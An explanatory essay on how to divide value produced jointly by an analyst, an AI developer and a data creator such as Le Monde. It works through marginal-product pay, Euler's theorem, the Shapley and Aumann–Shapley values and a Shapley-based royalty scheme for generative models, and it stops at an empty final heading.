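# Dividing Credit for Jointly Produced Value Between People and AI

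## The problem of dividing jointly produced value

The problem of dividing jointly produced value is deciding how much of a result to credit to each of the people, organisations and things that produced it. The problem is much older than computing. In economics, the idea that workers deserve pay in proportion to what they contribute goes back to John Bates Clark's *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899). The mathematician Lloyd Shapley took up a neater version in 1951, according to Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021). He asked how the members of a team should split a bonus they earn for solving a problem.

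Artificial intelligence adds new parties to this problem. A large language model is a program that produces text after its developer has trained it on an enormous body of writing. It could do very little without that writing, and most of the writers neither run nor use the model.

### The contributors to one report

Suppose an analyst in Paris uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write a report on the French housing market and sells it to a client. Some of the chatbot's material comes from the newspaper Le Monde, which signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in March 2024. According to *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026), the agreement lets OpenAI use the newspaper's journalism for training and in ChatGPT's answers.

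An article can enter the analyst's report in two ways. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so an article used in training has a small, diffuse effect on everything the model later writes. The system can also fetch an article as input context, which the model reads while composing a particular answer. Contracts can treat the two uses separately. Le Monde's 2025 agreement with Perplexity, another AI company, covers answers but excludes training.

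The analyst is the user-worker, the person who uses a model to produce something of value. Le Monde and its journalists are data creators, who produce work that the developer uses in training or the system retrieves. OpenAI is the developer, which builds and owns the model. The owners of the computing equipment, who may be separate companies, also contribute, as do the data workers, who are paid to label, write, rate or correct training material.

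*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) lists the parties differently, as creators, publishers, platforms, the AI industry and readers or users. It treats individual creators and the readers or users as the main sources of value, and the organisations between them as intermediaries. It has no separate group for data workers or equipment owners, though both contributed to the analyst's report. It does separate journalists from newspapers, which matters because, as Wührl and colleagues point out, publishers sometimes license work without its creators' consent. People also hold more than one role. If the analyst has published earlier reports online, the model may have learned from those too.

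A share that goes to "the data creator" may therefore need dividing again. Le Monde passes 25% of its AI licensing revenue to its staff journalists through a yearly bonus. Nielsen (2024), in *Whose Data, Whose Value?*, discusses a harder case, the discussion site Reddit. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge many AI developers for access to its data. Users wrote the posts, while Reddit paid for the servers, kept the site running and attracted the people who made posting worthwhile. Nielsen imagines the users winning part of the proceeds and then having to agree on how to divide it, with the longest-standing and most prolific users asking for more.

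An AI model cannot own money or sign a contract, so any share a calculation assigns to it goes to the developer, which pays its employees, data workers, equipment suppliers and investors on the terms it has agreed with them. Showing that a model accounts for a third of a report's value is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI should receive a third of the price. That conclusion also requires a reason why owning the model entitles the company to the value the model adds.

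### Causing, deserving and being paid

Arguments about shares often run together three questions: what caused the result, who deserves a reward for it, and who should receive money.

The causal question is what difference each contributor made. On one reading, the difference a worker makes to the value of output measures how important that worker's labour was as a partial cause of it. Behrle defends this reading as at least coherent in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*. But many partial causes don't matter morally. Nobody thinks electricity has earned anything, for example, even though the report would not exist without it.

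Desert is a moral matter, and philosophers usually treat it as a three-place relation in which someone deserves something on some basis. Contribution and effort are both candidates for the basis, but people who make equal efforts can make unequal contributions. For example, two journalists might investigate the same housing scandal with equal care and publish equally good articles, but ChatGPT happens to retrieve only one of the articles for the analyst. Only one journalist made a difference to the analyst's report, but it is far from obvious that only that journalist deserves anything. Behrle adds that a person can deserve something only on the basis of facts that are really about that person. The size of the difference someone makes, however, often depends heavily on what other people have done.

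Payment can have a basis other than causation or desert. A contract or statute may require it, or somebody may judge it a sensible way to keep journalists writing. Existing payments for news are made on mixed grounds. According to Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023), the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in 2023 and received access to OpenAI's technology and expertise as part of the arrangement. The two did not disclose the price. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a deal worth up to $50 million a year for Meta to use News Corp's content in its AI products, and a deal between the British publisher Reach and Amazon in which payment depends on usage. Around a dozen other claims against OpenAI had gone to court instead.

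Because these prices also reflect bargaining strength, legal risk and side benefits, none of them measures how much the journalism added. Le Monde's chief executive told Brooker that people who read the paper's stories on ChatGPT become subscribers 20 times more often than those who read them on Facebook, which would make a deal attractive to the paper even at a low fee.

A law can directly create a right to payment. New Vision's *French media hails new law on revenue-sharing with internet giants* (2026) reports that the French parliament adopted a law in November 2026 that should, at least in theory, oblige large search and social media platforms to pay media companies when they display their content. Display triggers the payment, so nobody first has to show that the article made the platform's service more valuable, or by how much.

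Some schemes try to tie payment to use. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a collective licence whose payments take account of how much of a publisher's content goes into an AI answer and whether the answer credits the publisher. A publisher may receive less when the AI uses an article only to check a fact. This is closer to paying for contribution, but the amount of text used doesn't measure the value it adds, since a single figure from a long article might be the one thing the analyst's client wanted.

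### A worked example

Whether contributions can be measured at all is easier to examine in a case small enough to calculate. The terms for describing such a case come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve by acting together.

A *player* is any person, organisation, dataset or model that the calculation treats as one contributor. A *coalition* is any subset of the players, including a single player, all of them, or none. A *value function*, written *v*(*S*), gives the value that each coalition *S* could produce without the other players. The *marginal contribution* of a player *i* to a coalition *S* that does not yet include *i* is the value that *i* adds on joining:

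*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

Most of the difficulty lies in defining the value function, because it describes situations that mostly never happen. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated video that features several creators' likenesses. If the video earns advertising revenue, then *v*(*S*) is the revenue that a video featuring only the creators in *S* would have earned. Value need not be money. *AME* (2026), which deals with AI-generated images, scores a coalition by the average similarity between the images it can generate and a target image. The value function must also specify what replaces a missing player. When a coalition has no base model, *AME* substitutes a standard older one, so the coalition is scored with a default model rather than with none.

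In this example, the players are a user-worker W (the analyst), a developer M (OpenAI) and a data creator D (Le Monde). M also includes the data workers and equipment owners, and D includes the journalists. The example assumes that there is no model without M and that M can train only on D's archive. This last assumption is false of any real chatbot, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The figures could be in euros.

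| Coalition | Value | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | Nothing |
| W | 40 | A report from the analyst's own reading |
| M | 0 | Nothing, since the model has no training data |
| D | 0 | Nothing new, only the archive |
| W and M | 40 | The analyst's own report, since an untrained model is no help |
| W and D | 40 | The analyst's own report, since the archive is too big to read |
| M and D | 20 | An automatic digest that nobody has directed or checked |
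| W, M and D | 100 | The full report |

D's marginal contribution depends on the group D joins. D adds 0 when joining W, 20 when joining M, and 60 when joining both. Likewise, M adds 0 when joining W, 20 when joining D, and 60 when joining both. W adds 40 alone or when joining either M or D, but 80 when joining both.

The most natural way to state a contributor's importance is to ask what would be lost without them. Take away each player in turn from the full group:

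- Without W, M and D make 20, so the loss is 100 − 20 = 80.
- Without M, W and D make 40, so the loss is 100 − 40 = 60.
- Without D, W and M make 40, so the loss is 100 − 40 = 60.

The analyst can truthfully say that 80 of the 100 depended on the analyst, and the developer and the newspaper can each say that 60 depended on them. These losses add up to 200, but there is only 100 to divide, so the three cannot all receive the full amount that depended on them.

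The excess comes from counting the same value more than once. The 100 breaks into three pieces: 40 that W can make alone, 20 that needs both M and D, and 40 that needs all three. Removing W destroys the first and last pieces, while removing either M or D destroys the second and last. The sum of the losses therefore counts W's own 40 once, the 20 twice and the final 40 three times, which gives 40 + 40 + 120 = 200. Behrle's *You Didn’t Earn That* describes a more extreme case, in which one of two workers in an economy makes a difference equal to the whole output but could make no difference without the other. Removing either worker loses the whole output, so the two losses add up to twice what there is to share.

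Halving every loss would bring the total down to the correct 100 and give W 40, M 30 and D 30. But W, whose absence causes the largest loss, would then receive only what W could have made alone, and the whole gain from working together would go to M and D. There may be an argument for that result, but the removal figures don't provide one. Giving each player only what it could make alone distributes too little, because W gets 40, the others get nothing, and the remaining 60 is unassigned.

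Removal losses can also be too small. Suppose a second newspaper holds an exact copy of D's archive. Removing either archive alone then doesn't reduce the value, because the other replaces it, but removing both reduces it by 60. This matters in practice because researchers have long valued training data by a method they call "leave one out," in which they remove one item at a time and record how much the model's performance changes. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University, objects in Stanford HAI's account that the method misses the interactions between items.

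### Five positions on the shares

There are five main positions on what should replace the removal losses. The marginal-product view, which Clark founded and the economist N. Gregory Mankiw has defended more recently, is that each input should earn the extra output that one more unit of it yields while the other inputs stay fixed. Supporters of the Shapley value would give each player the average of its marginal contributions over every order in which the players could join, so W would receive about 53 and M and D about 23 each. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) applies this method to publishers whose work goes into AI answers. A third view, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, is that when people produce something jointly, there is no fact about who produced which part, and so no individual shares to discover. Others treat shares as terms of cooperation, to be set so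 that contributors stay willing to take part. Many of them look to the core, the set of divisions under which no coalition receives less than it could produce alone. In this example, W could receive anything from 40 to 80 under such a division. Defenders of collective claims hold that much of the value depends on what large groups of people do only together, and that the group, rather than each member separately, has the claim to be paid for it.

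## Paying each input its marginal product

On the marginal-product view, competitive markets already pay contributors for what they add, so nobody needs to calculate shares separately. The analyst's hourly fee would settle near the value that one more hour of work brings in. Likewise, the rent on a computer would settle near the value of adding one more computer, and the price of a licence from Le Monde near the value of adding one more batch of articles. In *The Distribution of Wealth*, John Bates Clark argued that free competition tends to give labour what labour creates and the owners of capital what their capital creates.

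Socialists of Clark's day charged that employers regularly robbed workers of part of what they produced. Clark accepted that if this were true, every right-minded person should become a socialist, and he set out to show that it was false. He credited Henry George with prompting his search for a way to separate the product of labour from that of other inputs. George had claimed that wages match what a person can produce on land too poor to charge rent for, but Clark found it absurd that what squatters earned on such land should set the pay of watchmakers and mill hands.

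Ordinary firms gave him a better place to look. A hundred sailors can run a steamship, but a hundred and five may run it better. The owners already cover the cost of the ship with the original crew, so any improvement is the product of the five extra sailors' labour alone. If the owners offer the five less than the improvement is worth, a rival shipowner has a reason to offer more, and if the five demand more than it is worth, the owners do better without them.

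The rest of the crew then earn the same wage, if they are interchangeable. When the sailor at the helm leaves, another takes the helm, and only the least important work goes undone. Losing any one sailor therefore costs the owners only what the least needed sailor added. Clark concluded that people of equal ability earn that amount even when their own work is indispensable.

### The firm's choice and Euler's theorem

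Economists now usually state the argument with a production function, a formula for the output that given amounts of inputs yield. Suppose a firm sells housing reports, which it makes with *L* units of analysts' labour and *K* units of computing, a form of capital. Its output, in euros, is

*Y* = *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.4

The firm has 100 units of computing, and a unit of labour costs €0.60. With 50 units of labour, one more would add about €0.79, so the firm gains by hiring, but with 200 units the last one adds about €0.46, so it gains by cutting back. It settles at 100 units, where one more adds the €0.60 it costs. The same reasoning applies to computing, whose marginal product at that point is €0.40. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain the role of competition for both inputs. A rival firm will bid for an input that earns less than its marginal product,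 and the current employer will drop one that costs more than its marginal product.

The firm now pays 100 × €0.60 = €60 for labour and 100 × €0.40 = €40 for computing. These payments add up to €100, exactly the value of its output. With this production function, labour receives 60% of the output's value and computing 40%, whatever quantities of each the firm uses.

The result depends on constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying every input by some number *t* multiplies output by *t* as well:

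*F*(*tL*, *tK*) = *t* × *F*(*L*, *K*)

Differentiating both sides with respect to *t*, and then setting *t* to 1, gives Euler's theorem for this case:

*L* × (marginal product of labour) + *K* × (marginal product of capital) = *F*(*L*, *K*)

A small increase in both inputs shows why these payments add up to the whole product. If the firm uses 1% more of each, its output rises by 1%. The extra labour accounts for 0.6 of that percentage point and the extra computing for 0.4, while the effect of combining the two increases is negligible. According to the HET Website, a history of economic thought, Clark was the first to show that such payments use up the product, between 1889 and 1891. Knut Wicksell and Philip Wicksteed soon reached the same result independently.

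Marginal-product payments add up to 100% of the output without being scaled down. This is an advantage over removal losses, which can add up to more than the whole output. A firm also loses money if it pays an input too much or too little.

### Data as a third input

The sum changes once data enter the formula. Let *D* be the amount of data the firm uses, and give it an exponent of 0.2:

*Y* = *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.4 × *D*^0.2

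A firm that pays every input its marginal product now owes 60% of its output for labour, 40% for computing and 20% for data, or €120 on €100 of output. In the general version of Euler's theorem, if multiplying all inputs by *t* multiplies output by *t* to the power *r*, the payments equal *r* times output, and here *r* is 1.2.

The 0.2 is an invented figure, but there is a reason to add it to the other exponents without shrinking them. Suppose the firm opens an exact copy of its Paris office in Lyon. The new office needs its own analysts and computers, since an analyst cannot work in two offices at once, but it can use the same archive. Doubling labour and computing therefore doubles output with no new data, so the exponents on labour and computing already sum to 1. If the firm also doubles its archive and the extra data help, output more than doubles, reaching about 2.3 times its original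 level with these exponents. Economists call a good nonrival when many people can use it at once, and Jones and Tonetti trace data's increasing returns to this property in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020).

Paying labour and computing their marginal products uses up the whole €100 and leaves nothing for a data creator such as Le Monde, even though its archive has a marginal product worth €20. The newspaper can still get paid if it has a legal right to withhold the archive, but then either another input must accept less than its marginal product or the firm must charge more than a competitive price. The Aumann–Shapley method, an extension of the Shapley value to inputs that come in continuous amounts, brings the total back to 100% by averaging marginal products over smaller scales of production, but competition does not produce that average by itself.

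Real data are not perfectly nonrival. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that ageing, contamination and overuse can make a dataset less useful, and that buyers pay a premium for exclusive access. They propose writing output as

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*, *D*, *A*)

where *A* stands for technology, because folding data into capital, labour or technology would hide the ways in which data differ from all three. They deliberately leave *f* unspecified. Estimating it would ideally take records of which datasets each AI firm used, how its models performed and what revenue they earned, and no such records are public. Research on language models does suggest that performance improves with the size of the dataset, with exponents typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Those exponents describe scores on technical measures, however, and nobody knows how they translate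 into euros.

### AI in recent production functions

Most economists who model AI leave out data and treat AI as a kind of capital, or as something that changes what capital can do. These models depend crucially on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. The inputs mainly complement each other when the elasticity is below 1 and mainly replace each other when it is above 1.

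Trammell and Korinek show that labour's share of output depends on whether AI makes capital a good substitute for labour. If AI only makes capital more productive, and the two remain complements, labour becomes the scarce input. Wages then rise somewhat, and labour's share moves towards 100%. If AI makes capital a good substitute for labour, firms can keep adding capital without running short of workers, and capital's share moves towards 100%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to bring about the second outcome, although capital's share in developed countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, but additional robots remain useful because they don't need workers to operate them.

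Aggregate estimates so far suggest that AI and other inputs are complements. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) add AI to a production function as a separate capital input and estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and a bundle of equipment and high-skill labour. AI's weight in production is only about 2.4%. In their model, halving the price of AI capital raises output by about 1%, while doubling AI's weight lowers output by about 1.9%, because production then depends more on an input that is still scarce. Their quality-adjusted measure of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, and with the input changing this fast, the elasticity may not stay the same for long.

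Wages and labour's share can also move in opposite directions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) identifies two thresholds for how easily AI replaces labour. More AI capital reduces labour's share above the lower threshold, but reduces the wage only above the higher one. With the values the paper uses, 10% more AI capital raises the wage and cuts labour's share by about 1%, holding other capital and working hours fixed. An analyst could therefore add more value per hour and earn more than before, while analysts as a group receive a smaller share of their firms' sales.

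None of this divides AI's share among the people behind it. Luduvice and Pinheiro measure AI through the specialised chips that train and run models, so they don't separately measure whatever Le Monde's articles add. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) treats AI as something that workers make, some doing work that AI can replace and others doing work that complements it. Its formula therefore includes the people who build AI, but it still doesn't isolate the contribution of the writing.

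He, Yang and Zhao (2026) do include data in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*. Their production function uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing used to build it. They find that the marginal value of better data rises increasingly steeply as the developer aims for a more capable model.

As a simplified case, suppose a model's error falls with the square root of training spending, so that halving the error costs four times as much, and that better data cut the necessary spending by a quarter. A developer that would otherwise spend €100 million to reach its target saves €25 million. One that wants half the error would otherwise spend €400 million, so the same improvement in data quality saves it €100 million. He and colleagues conclude that data are close to a commodity for developers with modest targets and a bottleneck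 for those at the frontier. The same archive can thus have a small marginal product for one company and a large one for another, though the journalists did the same work.

### An input's product and its owner's desert

Clark claimed that workers have a right to what they create, but he left open whether a rule giving people their product is just in the highest sense, calling that question "a matter of pure ethics". Mankiw (2010) went further in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, arguing that each person's income in a competitive economy reflects the value of their contribution, and that people who contribute more deserve more.

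Mankiw's second argument relies on the freedom to leave. If any group can leave and produce on its own, only divisions in the core will last. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that as the number of participants grows, the core shrinks to the outcomes of a competitive market. But the argument works only with many participants. In the earlier example, with one analyst, one developer and one newspaper, the analyst could receive anything from 40 to 80 within the core.

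The claim that people deserve what their inputs add to output is most plausible for labour, because workers at least do the work themselves. A computer adds the same amount to output whether its owner saved up for it, inherited it or stole it. The economist Robert Solow made a similar point in a reply to Mankiw, which Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* reprinted in part. He wrote that being born gorgeous, smart or tall can raise the market value of a person's marginal product but does not add to what the person deserves.

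The people who produce data often don't own it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the original creators. Even a licence fee equal to an archive's marginal product would usually go to the company that owns the articles, with no share for the writers. Full automation would widen this gap between owners and producers across the economy. Nearly all output would count as the product of capital, yet 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel.

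Even for labour, the marginal product depends on more than the worker. In the housing-report firm, an equally good hour of analysis adds €0.79 when 50 units of labour share the computers and €0.46 when 200 do. The analyst does not seem to deserve less just because colleagues arrived.

Mankiw's best evidence is that few people resent the fortunes of J. K. Rowling or Steven Spielberg, while many resent bankers who kept their bonuses thanks to a government bailout. That intuition seems sound, but it doesn't fit his theory well. The imagined entrepreneur in *Defending the One Percent* (2013) grows rich because there are "many buyers and only one seller", which is a monopoly. A novel, like a newspaper archive, is nonrival, and its author can charge for copies because of copyright. People may think Rowling deserves her money because she wrote the books, whatever her marginal product was. Baumann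 also objects, in *Poor Arguments for the Rich?*, that Mankiw doesn't settle the criteria for desert, how to measure it, or how to convert it into an amount of income. Mankiw grants that economic facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to receive.

### Competition, constant returns and measurable inputs

Clark argued that wages would tend towards marginal products in a frictionless economy where population, capital, technology and tastes had stopped changing. He never said that actual wages equal marginal products. Mankiw also excludes externalities (effects on people outside the transaction) and favours subsidies for activities, such as basic research, that benefit others. Published journalism plausibly has such benefits too.

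AI markets are far from this ideal. A monopolist in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* hires the two kinds of labour in the same proportions as competitive firms would, but produces less AI. He et al. argue that developers can buy good data for less than it is worth to them, even without market power over creators, because they can test a dataset's quality by experiment while its seller has only a rough idea of it.

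The second condition is constant returns to scale, which shared data violate. The third is that the amount of each input can be measured. Economists have long disputed whether this is true of capital, and Amartya Sen doubts that even a well-defined marginal product shows who produced what. Data have no agreed unit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that AI researchers count tokens, the small fragments of text that models process, while economists discuss datasets and regulators deal with individual records. Sellers use rough substitutes. HarperCollins licensed nonfiction books for AI training at $5,000 a title, a flat price that cannot match the marginal product of every book.

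The method also requires inputs that can vary by small amounts. Clark conceded that a machine often needs exactly one operator, and that a second would add nothing. Le Monde could license one more article, but it contributes its whole archive, just as OpenAI contributes a whole model. When contributors join or stay out as a block, the marginal product of each is the output lost by removing it entirely, so the double counting returns.

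## Averaging each contributor's marginal contribution: the Shapley value

In the example of the analyst (W), the developer (M) and the newspaper (D), the removal losses add up to more than 100 because each is calculated as if that contributor arrived last. Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, was to let the contributors join one at a time, credit each with what it adds on arrival, and average each contributor's credits over every order. Only one contributor comes last in each order, so the credits in that order add up to exactly 100.

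### The six orders of arrival

Three players can join in six different orders:

| Order | W adds | M adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, M, D | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| W, D, M | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| M, W, D | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| M, D, W | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| D, W, M | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| D, M, W | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

In the first order, the analyst starts alone and makes a report worth 40. The developer then brings a model, which adds nothing without training data. The newspaper's archive comes last and raises the value to 100. The newspaper is credited with 60 only because it came last, and if it swaps places with the developer, the developer gets the 60 instead. The full report needed all three contributions at once, so none of these orders describes what happened, and there is no reason to prefer one. The Shapley value therefore weights all six orders equally.

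For *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = the sum, over every coalition *S* without *i*, of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *s* is the number of players in *S*, and *s*! means *s* × (*s* − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. For the analyst, that proportion is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after M alone, 1/6 for arriving after D alone and 1/3 for arriving last, which gives

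40/3 + 40/6 + 40/6 + 80/3 = 53.3

Averaging also helps when a second newspaper holds an exact copy of D's archive, so that removing either one alone causes no loss. In a Shapley calculation with four players, one archive is always added before the other and can receive credit, and each newspaper receives about 6.7.

### Four axioms and one rule

Plenty of other formulas would also divide 100 into three parts. The usual argument for this one is Shapley's proof that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

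- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the value that all the players produce together.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, each player's share under it is the sum of that player's shares under the two.

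The worked example shows why these conditions allow only one division. Its 100 splits into three pieces: 40 that W can make alone, 20 that needs both M and D, and 40 that needs all three. Additivity means each piece can be divided separately and the shares added. In the second piece, W adds nothing to any coalition and so gets nothing. M and D are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to total 20, so each gets 10. By the same reasoning, W gets all of the first piece, and each of the three gets 13.3 from the third. The totals are 53.3 for W and 23.3 each for M and D.

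Every value function breaks up this way, although some of the pieces can be negative. With two identical archives, for instance, the same 60 appears once for each newspaper, and two negative pieces subtract the excess. The players in a negative piece share the deduction equally.

Symmetry and the null player condition become moral claims when the shares are paid in money. Symmetry gives the developer and the newspaper 23.3 each because they are interchangeable in the table of values. Their shares would be equal even if OpenAI had spent a hundred times as much as Le Monde, or if the journalists had risked their lives for the articles. The null player condition gives nothing to a journalist whose work never affects any answer, however hard or careful that work was. Someone who thinks effort or need should affect pay will reject at least one of these conditions.

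Efficiency rules out distributing more value than there is, which would be impossible anyway. But it also requires the whole amount to go to the players on the list. Someone who thinks some of the value is owed to public education, or is due to luck, might want to hold part of it back.

Additivity is mostly a technical condition. If OpenAI settled with its publishers every month, additivity would ensure that twelve monthly calculations gave the same total as one annual calculation. That convenience is hard to feel strongly about, but the proof relies on additivity to split the problem into parts.

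The same theorem can also be used where nobody is owed anything. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to changes in business statistics. In its opening example, an online service's rate of successful requests falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, even though the rate improves at both of its data centres, because the weaker centre has taken on five times as many requests. The Shapley value can divide the fall between the changes at each centre, and symmetry and the null player condition keep the explanation from being arbitrary.

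### The Aumann–Shapley value for divisible inputs

The firm that sold housing reports owed €120 on €100 of output when it paid labour, computing and data their marginal products. Its inputs come in hours, machines and articles, so treating them as three large players doesn't describe the firm well. Shapley and the mathematician Robert Aumann extended the method to inputs of this kind in the 1970s.

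Suppose that every small unit of labour, computing and data is a separate player, and that all of them arrive in random order. With so many players, the crowd that has arrived at any moment contains nearly the same fraction *t* of each input. The next hour of labour therefore adds what it would add in a scaled-down copy of the firm, with *tL* units of labour, *tK* of computing and *tD* of data. Since an hour is equally likely to arrive at any stage, its credit is its average marginal product over all scales from 0 to 1. For labour as a whole, the Aumann–Shapley value is

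*L* × ∫₀¹ (marginal product of labour at *tL*, *tK*, *tD*) d*t*

With exponents of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the marginal product at scale *t* is *t*^0.2 times its full-scale level. It is about 63% of that level when the firm is a tenth of its actual size and 87% when the firm is half its size. The average of *t*^0.2 between 0 and 1 is 1/1.2, or about 83%, so every payment shrinks by the same proportion:

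| Input | Marginal-product payment | Aumann–Shapley payment |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | €60 | €50.00 |
| Computing | €40 | €33.33 |
| Data | €20 | €16.67 |
| Total | €120 | €100.00 |

The shares are thus 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%. Under constant returns to scale, marginal products would be the same at every scale, so no payment would shrink. Clark's division is therefore a special case of this one. With less regular production functions, the payments may shrink at different rates.

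The firm might find these payments hard to sustain. It pays €0.50 for each of its 100 units of labour, although the last one adds €0.60. A rival that took its data without paying could offer the analysts €0.60, so the division needs a contract or a law to enforce it.

It also depends on the inputs being divisible among many independent owners. The firm produces nothing if any input is missing, so if one owner controlled all the labour, another all the computing and a third all the data, each would be indispensable. The ordinary Shapley value would then give each owner a third, whatever the exponents in the production function were. Data would earn 33.3% instead of 16.7%, even though the articles would contribute to the reports in the same way as before.

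### A royalty scheme for generated pictures

Using the Shapley value in practice requires values for coalitions that never existed. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for the copyright owners whose work is used in training. Nobody knows how much revenue a model trained on only some of their works would have earned, so the scheme instead bases a coalition's value on the probability that such a model would generate a given output.

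The calculation starts after a user has generated something, such as a picture *x*. For each subset *S* of the copyright owners, the developer trains a model on the works of those owners and finds how likely that model would have been to produce the same picture. The value of the coalition is the logarithm of this likelihood:

*v*(*S*) = log *p*(*x*, given a model trained on *S*)

Wang and colleagues also give a version that accounts for the user's prompt and compares each model with a baseline trained only on public-domain work. The baseline subtracts the same amount from every coalition's value, so it cancels out of each marginal contribution and the Shapley values don't change. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of the likelihood.

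Suppose that, compared with the baseline, the picture becomes 8 times as likely when the developer adds painter A's paintings, twice as likely with painter B's, and 64 times as likely with both. The values are 3 bits, 1 bit and 6 bits. A contributes 3 bits if added first and 5 if added second, an average of 4, while B contributes 1 or 3, an average of 2. Dividing by the total of 6 gives A two-thirds of the royalty and B one-third. If the user paid €1 and the developer set aside 60% for copyright owners, A would receive 40 cents and B 20 cents. Before dividing the royalty, the scheme replaces any negative Shapley value with zero, so no painter owes money.

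Without the logarithm, the calculation would use the increases in likelihood themselves, and the painters would split the royalty about 55 to 45 instead. Neither version measures how much less the user would have paid for a picture from a model that had never seen B's work.

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on WikiArt, a collection of roughly 80,000 artworks by more than 1,000 artists. They chose separate sets of paintings by four well-known artists and fine-tuned an existing image model, Stable Diffusion, on different combinations of the sets. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small amount of new material, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. Four sets have 16 possible combinations, counting the one with no paintings. They repeated the test with the logos of four brands and averaged each set of shares over 20 images.

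The largest share went to the artist whose style the picture most resembled. When a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh and Monet, or of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the scheme credited the artists in the blend. In a test with ordinary photographs, where the target images showed aquarium fish, the four sources ranked in the expected order: aquarium fish, other fish, aquatic mammals, furniture. Tests on text gave similar results. For a passage from the proceedings of the European Parliament, the owner of that dataset had a high Shapley value and the other owners had values close to zero, because their datasets were mostly in English.

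These results are encouraging, but the problems were fairly easy. Both the training captions and the prompts named the artist. Stable Diffusion had also already learned from a huge number of web images, which almost certainly included reproductions of Van Gogh and Monet. A model "without" Van Gogh had therefore probably seen some of his paintings, so the comparison measures what an additional set of them contributed.

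The logo experiment shows a flaw in the payout. Wang and colleagues asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, neither of which was among the four brands in the calculation. Each of the four received a share of about a quarter, which they consider sensible. But under the null player condition, a brand that contributed nothing to a Coca-Cola logo should receive nothing. The shares are nearly equal because the scheme divides each owner's value by the total, so they add up to 100% even if every value is tiny. A fixed royalty pool would therefore go entirely to the four brands, even though they contributed almost nothing to the picture.

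Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with efficiency. Efficiency ensures that the Shapley values add up to the total number of bits, but the scheme uses them only as proportions for dividing an unrelated sum of money. Any rule with positive results could be scaled to fit that sum. They suggest considering semivalues, a wider family of averages that does not require efficiency. One member, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every coalition a player could join. In the worked example it gives W 50 and the other two 20 each, which scale up to 55.6, 22.2 and 22.2. These are close to the Shapley shares of 53.3, 23.3 and 23.3, but without efficiency the four-axiom argument no longer shows that the Shapley value is the only suitable rule.

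The developer chooses how much to set aside for copyright owners. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating this amount too, by adding the developer as a player without whom every coalition is worth zero. In their tests, the developer's share was then much larger than any artist's or brand's.

Three simple cases with a developer and four artists show what determines the shares. If each artist adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the developer gets 50% and each artist 12.5%. If any one artist's paintings would work as well as all four artists' paintings together, the developer gets 80% and each artist 5%. If the picture is impossible without all four artists, everyone gets 20%. The developer is indispensable in all three cases but gets the largest share when the artists can replace one another.

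Developers could also influence the figures. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) show in *FU-AUTHOR* that a company can keep the value of authors' works while shifting the credit to copyright-free data of its choosing, without altering the authors' data or breaking the payment scheme's rules. Reserving a fixed portion of revenue for copyright owners would offer some protection, because none of it could be credited to the copyright-free data, but in the 2024 scheme the company sets the portion. Copyright owners may also be able to raise their own share by submitting several copies of the same work.

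The CSPLA, which advises the French culture ministry on copyright, discusses applying the Shapley value to protected cultural datasets in a report on paying for cultural content. But when Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Wang, examined 73 public data deals, they found that most of the value went to companies that aggregate data. The royalties they could document for creators rounded to zero.

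### Mulligan on what AI companies deserve

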